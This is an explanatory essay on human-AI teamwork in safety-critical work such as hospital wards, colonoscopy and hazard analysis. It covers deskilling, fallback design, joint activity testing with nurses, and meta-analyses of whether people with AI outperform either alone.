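A colonoscopy study comes closer to measuring whether people get worse at a task after an AI starts to help with it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. Doctors there then performed some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after its introduction with those done in the three months before.

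Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the AI. Something else that changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or how busy the doctors were, could explain the result. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

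Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over years. They may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight polyps and searched less actively without it, a habit they might break within days. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, test all of them without it every few months, and check whether those who had declined recovered. Until someone does this, the Polish figures give hospitals good reason to monitor their own staff, but no reliable way to predict how much their performance will decline.

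### Designing the fallback

The first decision is whether to rely on a person at all, which for Bainbridge depends mainly on how fast the failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure takes only seconds and gives no warning, the response has to be automatic. If that response can't be made reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. When people have a little longer, thoroughly practised routines can give them time to think.

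People who have to take over need early warning that the system is approaching its limits. Automation can hide this by compensating for a problem. Suppose an AI agent adjusts a patient's oxygen supply to keep the level in the blood at 94 percent. As the patient's lungs fail, it raises the flow from 2 litres a minute to 4 after one hour, 8 after two hours and 15 after three, the most the mask can deliver. The blood level looks normal throughout and then collapses. An alarm on the flow could go off an hour or more before an alarm on the blood level, which would sound only once the agent could not raise the flow any further.

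A system can also reduce its functions in steps. Bainbridge opposed gradual degradation in computers because people have trouble noticing it, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Partial operation can still meet that standard if every step down is obvious. When blood results are missing, the ward's software could switch to a simpler score, with a different name and colour, based on pulse, breathing and other bedside readings. If those readings also stopped, it would remove all scores, sound an alarm and show the list of patients to check first. Staff would know in advance what to do at each step.

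The last fallback is manual work, which the people on duty must be able to handle. If a nurse needs two minutes to work out a patient's score by hand, scoring 28 patients takes one nurse 56 minutes, or two nurses 28 minutes each. The nurses also need the patients' recent readings from a source that doesn't depend on the failed computer. Bainbridge endorsed a similar precaution for control rooms, with direct-wired displays showing the main information and software displays showing the detail.

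Nurses won't get enough practice from real failures. If the software fails four times a year and four of the ward's 24 nurses are on duty each time, each nurse will experience a failure about once every 18 months. If the ward does one round a week by hand and rotates the nurses, each nurse gets practice every six weeks, and this takes 56 minutes of nursing time a week. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

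Finally, the hospital should record when each failure began, when someone noticed it, when staff understood it and when they had finished checking the patients. These records would replace the guesses in the ward's table with measurements. They should include takeovers that went well, since these show how much time was left. Someone also has to review the records. Uber had video that would have revealed its operators' phone use if the company had reviewed it.

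Designers can write such measures into a system's requirements. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2026), which summarises research for the US military, lists requirements that include detecting degraded performance, finding its root cause, responding, making sure operators are ready, and retesting. Retesting is easy to forget in a hospital, where staff may start using the scores again as soon as they reappear. The researchers have demonstrated their method only in a simulation of crossing a minefield, where it led to fewer mine encounters than a degraded model did.

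### Tracing failures before building

Developers can look for failures in the exchanges between people and AI while the system is still a drawing. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

1. Draw the activity, with a separate lane for each person and machine.
2. Mark every point where information or a request crosses from one lane to another.
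3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each crossing.
4. Rewrite the relevant ones as specific failures of this system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list includes questions about whether the AI's output changes a lot when its input changes a little, whether the AI reports how uncertain it is, and whether it works in cases at the edge of what it was designed for. Other questions are about the person, who may use the output in ways the designer never intended or not use it at all.

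The researchers illustrate the method with an invented AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller can't make sense of the AI's recommendation in time. The researchers trace forward from this failure to its effects. If it happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the AI, or may follow its advice without understanding it. They also trace back to two possible causes, which are unusual data and a recommendation that keeps changing when its input changes slightly.

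Applied to the ward, the method might produce results like these.

| What crosses | Specific failure | Cause | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, from software to nurse | The alert keeps stopping and restarting | The score moves between 59 and 61, and the threshold is 60 | The nurse learns to ignore it | Start the alert at 60 and end it only below 50 |
| Failure notice, from software to charge nurse | She can't tell which patients it affects | Developers wrote the notice for technicians | Checks start late | Name the patients and the missing data |
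| Readings, from nurse to software | The software restarts without the night's readings | Nurses wrote them on paper during the failure | The new scores are out of date | Withhold scores until staff have entered the readings |

The last row shows a failure of recovery, which a team could easily miss if it stopped its analysis at takeover. Larwood and colleagues offer no evidence that their method finds more problems than existing methods, and they present it as an addition to conventional safety and human factors analysis. As with the interdependence analysis, anything missing from the original drawing will also be missing from the results.

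This kind of analysis follows one event over minutes or hours, but some failures build over months. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) divides the use of AI into four stages: allocating tasks, interacting, giving feedback and long-term adoption. It sorts the risks into six groups: badly calibrated trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of capability, conflicting goals, and anxiety and stress about technology.

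Their main claim is that these risks make one another worse. On the ward, nurses with too many alerts to check might start accepting the software's judgement to save time. They would then get less practice at assessing patients, become less confident in their own judgement and rely on the software even more. When it failed, every step of the takeover would take longer.

Remedies can start new chains of problems. A detailed explanation meant to help nurses question a score takes time to read, so a busy nurse may skip it and accept the score. Requiring nurses to give their own judgement first keeps them involved but adds to their workload. The danger may be greater where several AI agents work together, because one agent's mistake becomes another's input and people have trouble finding where the mistake started.

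Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of most of these links are untested. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for listing side effects to look for than for predicting them. A hospital that introduces explanations, for example, could check whether nurses begin to accept alerts faster.

### Keeping operators able to diagnose

The case of the Air France 447 pilots shows how much recovery depends on understanding the process. In *Steps Towards Meta-Theoretical Foundations for Resilient Human-AI Transformation in Industrial Systems*, Tammentie and Kant (2026) make this understanding a design goal for factories, using the example of glass tempering, which strengthens glass by heating it and then cooling it rapidly. They argue that choices about transparency and the division of tasks can greatly affect operators' skills. In the design they favour, operators keep enough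 understanding of the process to diagnose and correct anomalies when the AI fails.

If an AI sets the temperature of a glass furnace and panes start to break, an operator who sees only the recommended setting can either accept it or switch the AI off. An operator who also sees the glass thickness, heating time and cooling pressure, and who regularly chooses some of the settings, might find the cause, such as a blocked cooling nozzle.

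The case illustrates the argument but doesn't test it against plants with other designs. An earlier study of the same industry, *AI and the transformation of industrial work* (2024), is less optimistic. It warns that making AI understandable to line workers might not be feasible and concludes that resilience requires networks of experts.

The two positions are compatible if understanding the process and understanding the model are separate jobs. A nurse can learn to assess a breathless patient without knowing how the software weighs 40 variables. A specialist on call can investigate the model, as long as the nurse can keep patients safe until the specialist answers. The calculation of time needed should include the wait for the specialist.

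### Would full autonomy remove the problem?

If people are so bad at taking over, one response is to stop asking them to. The Tempe crash supports this approach, since automatic braking would probably have done better than a person with one second's notice. Bainbridge also accepted this approach for very fast failures.

Better automation can reduce harm even if it makes people worse at taking over. Suppose an AI fails 100 times a year and staff mishandle 10 percent of the takeovers, which makes ten harmful failures. A new version fails ten times a year, but staff are now so out of practice that they mishandle 60 percent. Harmful failures fall only to six, even though the AI fails a tenth as often. If regular practice kept the mishandled share at 10 percent, there would be one harmful failure a year.

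Full autonomy removes the sudden takeover only if the machine can reach a safe state by itself, as a car often can. In 2018 Arizona began requiring developers of driverless test cars to state that their vehicles could reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, for example by coming to a complete stop. Stopping gives people minutes instead of seconds to respond, but somebody still has to deal with the stopped car. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars overwhelmed the company's remote staff.

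Other systems have no such state. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so the automation has to keep it stable until it lands or a pilot takes over. Patients on a ward also keep getting worse after the software switches itself off. An agent that adjusts their oxygen could hold the last setting, but that would be safe only for patients whose needs stayed the same. A nurse would have to identify those patients.

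## Testing people and AI together

A hospital can switch its scoring software off for an evening to see how nurses manage without a score. Finding out what they do with a wrong score that looks like any other is harder. Testing the model and the nurses separately can't show this, because a wrong score may change how a nurse reads the patient's chart.

Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab began developing joint activity testing in 2020 to measure how people and AI perform together as cases become harder. Morey and Rayo report in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the lab has used it in several areas of healthcare and intelligence analysis.

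### How a joint test works

Suppose a team wants to test the imaginary ward's early-warning score with 24 nurses. It chooses 24 past patients whose outcomes it knows. The software did well on eight of them, moderately on eight and badly on eight, and each group includes some patients who are easy to assess and some who are hard. The team has to pick the patients deliberately because, if 5 percent of scores are badly wrong, a random sample of 24 patients would contain about one such score.

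Each nurse then judges 12 patients with the score and 12 without it. Half the nurses see the score for one set of 12, and the other half see it for the other set, so every patient is judged both ways and no nurse sees the same patient twice. The team records how accurate the judgements are and how long they take.

Next, the team plots performance against difficulty, with one line for nurses alone and one for nurses with the score. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page for potential licensees, calls these plots joint performance graphs. The team looks for a difficulty level at which performance with the score collapses or falls below that of nurses alone. A third line for the software alone would show whether nurses with the score do better than the software.

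The team must define difficulty before the test, for example by how many of a patient's readings conflict or how far the score is from the truth. If the team ranked patients afterwards by how badly the nurses had judged them, the line would slope downwards with any software.

Morey and Rayo designed the method partly to predict how a system will respond to untested situations. This is its most ambitious use and the hardest to trust, because a system can perform steadily on every case in a test and still collapse on slightly harder ones. A graph is therefore good evidence of graceful extensibility only up to the hardest case tested.

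### The nurse experiment

In June 2025, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods published a joint test of people and AI in *npj Digital Medicine*, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses as participants. Their lab's studies usually have 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

The participants acted as remote monitors. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care patients on a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details such as age, and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

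The experiment had four conditions. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the researchers' main results. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

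Annotations alone also had both benefits and harms, but both were smaller. Woods argued in 1985 that a machine's output is more useful as evidence than as a verdict, and annotations are closer to evidence. These results suggest that a hospital that chose annotations alone would get less of the benefit but also less harm.

Neither the participants nor the software did better on every patient. The software did poorly on some patients whom unaided participants assessed easily. But when participants saw a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

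The researchers think this happened because the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, much as early suggestions seem to have changed how pilots in the flight-planning study saw the weather. They don't attribute it to laziness or a conscious decision to let the software judge. The ratings show that judgements changed, but they are only indirect evidence of how people reached them.

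### What a loss of 110 percent means

A loss of more than 100 percent is possible here because the researchers measured how well people separated the two kinds of patient, and this separation can become negative.

Suppose people without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients an average of 3, a separation of 4 points. A 60 percent gain increases the separation to 6.4 points, for example with averages of 8.2 and 1.8. A 100 percent loss reduces it to zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 110 percent loss reduces it to −0.4, for example with averages of 4.8 and 5.2, so people are slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergency patients.

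An average can hide this reversal almost completely. If predictions help by 60 percent in 95 percent of cases and do 110 percent harm in the other 5 percent, the mean change is

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = 51.5 percent

A hospital that saw only this figure would conclude that the software improved its nurses' performance by about half. The average effect would stay positive until misleading predictions made up 35 percent of cases. Ordinary testing makes the problem worse because it includes few cases with misleading predictions, and a small test may include none.

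### Students, ten patients and a screen

Twelve of the participants, less than 3 percent, were licensed nurses, and most of the students were undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and the researchers say that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced ward staff would perform.

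The small number of patients is a less obvious limit. With 462 participants, chance differences between people are unlikely to explain such large effects. But all of them looked at the same ten patients, only some of whom had misleading predictions. A different ten might have produced a different loss, and adding participants wouldn't reveal this.

The task was also simpler than a night on a ward, because participants rated charts and treated nobody. A nurse on a ward can walk to the bed, see that a patient with a low score is grey and sweating, and may then correct the software's mistake. But a nurse with seven patients may never go to that bed because the score is low. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger, so its percentages shouldn't serve as forecasts for a hospital.

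The usual objection to such tests is their cost. If each judgement takes three minutes, the imaginary ward's test uses about 29 hours of nursing time, which a hospital could afford. The expertise needed to choose the cases, build a realistic display and analyse the results probably costs more. The lab is working on software for developing test cases and a guide to simpler analyses.

Reviewing a design costs less than testing it with nurses, and can rule out a poor design before anyone recruits them. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for reviewing how well a design supports five things teams do: detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, seeing a situation from another perspective and coordinating. Rayo says a design that does well on the rules still probably isn't ready for use until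 someone has tested it with people.

### Are people with AI better than either alone?

The nurse experiment tested one set of tools. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The results are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a difference of about 6.4 points.

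People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues call the first kind of improvement "augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for a combination that does better than both people alone and AI alone. A vendor's claim that nurses do better with its software can therefore be true even if the software would do better without the nurses.

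The figure for augmentation may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for synergy. The experiments also varied greatly, so neither average predicts the result for a particular product.

Much of the variation depended on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. Three tasks in a study by Cabrera and colleagues had the same design and the same AI accuracy, and two of them illustrate the pattern:

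| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. This is a hypothesis, since most of the experiments did not measure that ability separately.

The results for generative AI, such as large language models, are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers and found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The analysis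 excluded simple predictive models, so it is a better guide to a conversational assistant than to the ward's score.

### What a good partnership needs

Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where people and AI together do better than either could alone. For a choice between two options, arithmetic shows what complementarity requires.

Suppose a nurse and a program each judge whether 100 patients need an urgent visit. Both are right about 70 patients, only the nurse is right about 10, only the program is right about 15, and both are wrong about 5. The nurse alone scores 80 and the program 85. If they keep the answers on which they agree and settle a share r of their 25 disagreements correctly, together they score

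70 + 25 × r

To beat the program, they must settle more than 60 percent of the disagreements correctly. If they settle all of them correctly, they score 95.

Now suppose a better program is right about 95 patients, and the nurse is right about only two of the five it gets wrong. The two disagree about 19 patients, and the program is right about 17 of them. The pair must now settle more than 89 percent of these disagreements correctly to beat the program alone. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer errors for the nurse to correct, and she must be more selective about when to overrule it.

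The calculation also assumes that the nurse still has her own answer after seeing the program's, but the nurse experiment casts doubt on this. The participants and the software had different weaknesses, as complementarity requires, but misleading predictions removed the participants' advantage on patients they could have judged well alone.

Gonzalez and colleagues propose a framework for designing teams in which people and AI complement each other, organised around attention, memory and reasoning, together with the rules that coordinate them. On the ward, the software could monitor all 28 patients continuously while nurses look into cases that seem odd. It could retrieve similar past cases, and nurses could add what they know about a patient that nobody has recorded. People would set the goals and remain accountable, while the software would flag inconsistencies. The framework is useful for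 deciding what each side might contribute, but Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of its evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and prototypes.

People may get better at settling disagreements with an AI if they find out who was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants completed 30 trials in one session and were never told the correct answers. Among studies in which the AI explained its output, the effect size for synergy (g) was −0.31 without this feedback and 0.30 with it.

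The second figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap. A ward is also a poor place to learn from feedback, because nurses often can't tell afterwards whether an alert was right. A joint test could help with training as well as evaluation if the team showed nurses the outcome after each case.

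### If the AI alone is better

Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when an AI is more accurate than people, people can improve their accuracy just by always following it. Steyvers and Kumar ask why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should be involved at all in that case.

In some cases the person should not make that decision. If a program predicts patients' deterioration better than nurses do, and nurses' adjustments make its predictions worse, asking nurses to approve each prediction wastes their time and harms patients. It also makes them responsible for a result they didn't improve. The hospital would do better to let the software raise alerts without their approval and leave nurses to decide what to do at the bedside.

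But the hospital should first check what "better" means. Suppose the software alone misses 14 emergencies a year and causes 80 unnecessary visits, while nurses using the software miss 10 and cause 200. The software alone makes fewer mistakes, 94 compared with 210, but the nurses are the better choice if missing an emergency is more than 30 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weigh errors by how serious they are, and note that including people may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

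The comparison must also cover the same work for people and AI. A program that outperforms nurses at rating charts relies on readings that nurses take, and it can't help a patient breathe. If the test didn't include conditions such as a laboratory computer failure or a new disease, the program's advantage may disappear when they occur.

A poor combined result can also come from people ignoring good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology study in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own. The nurse experiment found the opposite problem, with people giving the AI too much weight, so a hospital needs to know which problem it has before it redesigns anything.

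Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than having both answer the same question. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average g for synergy was 0.22, but with so few results this could be due to chance. In the newer analysis of generative AI, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

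### When AI helps with the safety analysis

The same questions arise before a system reaches a ward, because engineers have begun to use AI to list the ways equipment might fail. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI's draft can narrow an engineer's thinking. The "shadow" is the set of hazards the engineer would otherwise have considered.

Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of hazards and an AI finds 65 percent. If the AI drafts the list and the engineer reviews it, four effects reduce the engineer's chance of finding what the AI missed. The draft frames the problem, which leaves 80 percent of the engineer's ability. Checking the draft takes up most of the effort, which leaves 30 percent of that. The engineer drops some findings that the AI didn't share and keeps 70 percent. Managers also cut the time to 60 percent, because the draft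 took only minutes. The engineer then finds

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 85 ≈ 8.6 percent

of the hazards that the AI missed, and the two together find 68 percent of all hazards.

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The engineer works alone | 85% |
| The AI drafts and the engineer reviews | 68% |
| The engineer does the analysis and the AI does the formatting and cross-referencing | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
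| The engineer makes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages follow from values that Siddique chose as plausible but nobody has measured in safety engineering. Some of the comparisons are also uneven. The 88 percent figure assumes three engineers, and with one, the same formula gives 84 percent. The 90 percent figure assumes the engineer has enough time. If managers cut the time to 60 percent there too, the figure falls to about 67 percent, no better than reviewing a draft.

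Siddique also calculates what share of hazards the AI must identify for people reviewing its draft to do as well as people working alone. He reports 74 percent, but his formula and values give about 84 percent. The higher threshold strengthens his case against having people review AI drafts.

There is some evidence that AI help can make people perform worse. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which it lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But the size of the effect in hazard analysis is unknown. The studies of language models he cites mostly report how much of the output was valid or useful, and a list of valid hazards can still omit the worst one.

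The model is most useful for planning a comparison. A hospital's safety team could have some engineers start from an AI draft and others make their own list first, give both groups equal time, and count the known hazards each group finds. An assessor can't tell from a finished hazard list which method produced it, so Siddique recommends asking who or what proposed each hazard and in what order the engineer and the AI worked.

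### Measuring more than accuracy

Two teams can be equally accurate but differ in how close they are to failure. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend measuring both a team's results and how it works, including how well it divides the work, how evenly the workload falls and how often it recovers from errors.

The ward could measure recovery in a simulated shift. If testers plant 20 wrong scores and staff correct nine within ten minutes, the recovery rate is 45 percent. If staff correct eight of the first ten but only one of the last ten, recovery has dropped during the shift, which the overall rate would not show. The drop may come from fatigue or a growing queue of tasks. The testers could also count alerts per nurse. If one of four nurses handles 12 of 20 alerts, the ward may be coping only because she is unusually fast.

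Evaluators should plot speed and accuracy on the same graph. Nurses who take twice as long to reach the same accuracy with the software have less time for other patients. If the software halves the time but nurses miss more emergencies, the hospital has to decide whether the time saved justifies the harm.

Staff opinions can't replace these measurements. AI Frontiers describes a study by METR in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Nurses who say a score saves them time may also be mistaken, although staff complaints can still help testers find out what went wrong.

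### Using the results to decide

A joint test shows how people perform on each kind of case but not how often each kind occurs, because the testers chose the mix. The hospital can estimate the real mix by running the software silently on its own patients. The table uses invented figures to combine test performance with the real mix for 1,000 emergencies.

| The prediction is | Emergencies | Caught by nurses alone | Caught by nurses with AI |
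|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 950 | 665 | 855 |
| Misleading | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 705 | 870 |

The AI helps nurses catch 165 more emergencies overall, but they catch 25 fewer among patients with misleading predictions (second row). Rejecting the AI because of that second result would harm many more patients than it protected. The hospital should instead find out who the patients with misleading predictions are. If most of them have chronic lung disease, it could switch the predictions off for that group and keep nearly all the benefit.

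The hospital should also check whether many predictions could be misleading at once. If the laboratory changes its units overnight, every prediction may be misleading until morning. In this example, nurses would catch about 30 percent of emergencies that night, compared with more than 70 percent without AI. Such nights are rare, so they would hardly change the yearly total of emergencies caught. The hospital therefore needs a separate safeguard for them, such as an alarm when many scores shift together.

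Before seeing any results, the hospital should decide which ones would lead it to reject the AI. Otherwise, it may excuse a severe drop in performance in one group of cases because the average gain is large and it has already spent the money. One possible rule is that nurses with the AI must catch at least 90 percent as many emergencies as nurses alone in every group of cases. In the misleading group, they would need to catch at least 36, but the nurses in the example catch only 15.

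A failed test need not end the project. AI Frontiers reports that organisations have used joint tests to decide whether to accept a technology, reject it or invest further in it, but doesn't name the organisations. The ward's team could replace the percentage with annotations, have nurses record a judgement first, or add a fixed rule for when to call nurses, regardless of the score.

The researchers warn against only correcting the mistakes that a test reveals. A vendor could retrain its model on the 50 patients until it predicted all of them correctly, but the nurses would be no better at noticing the next wrong prediction. The team should therefore repeat the test with new patients on whom the retrained model does badly.

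The results can then support the claim in the hospital's safety case that care is safe with this software, display and level of staffing. A randomised trial such as CONCERN's can add evidence about real patients, but its average result may not show a rare collapse in performance that a joint test would reveal. If the vendor updates the model or the hospital gives each nurse nine patients instead of seven, the old results may no longer apply. Repeating the hardest cases with a few nurses would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the hospital needs another full test.
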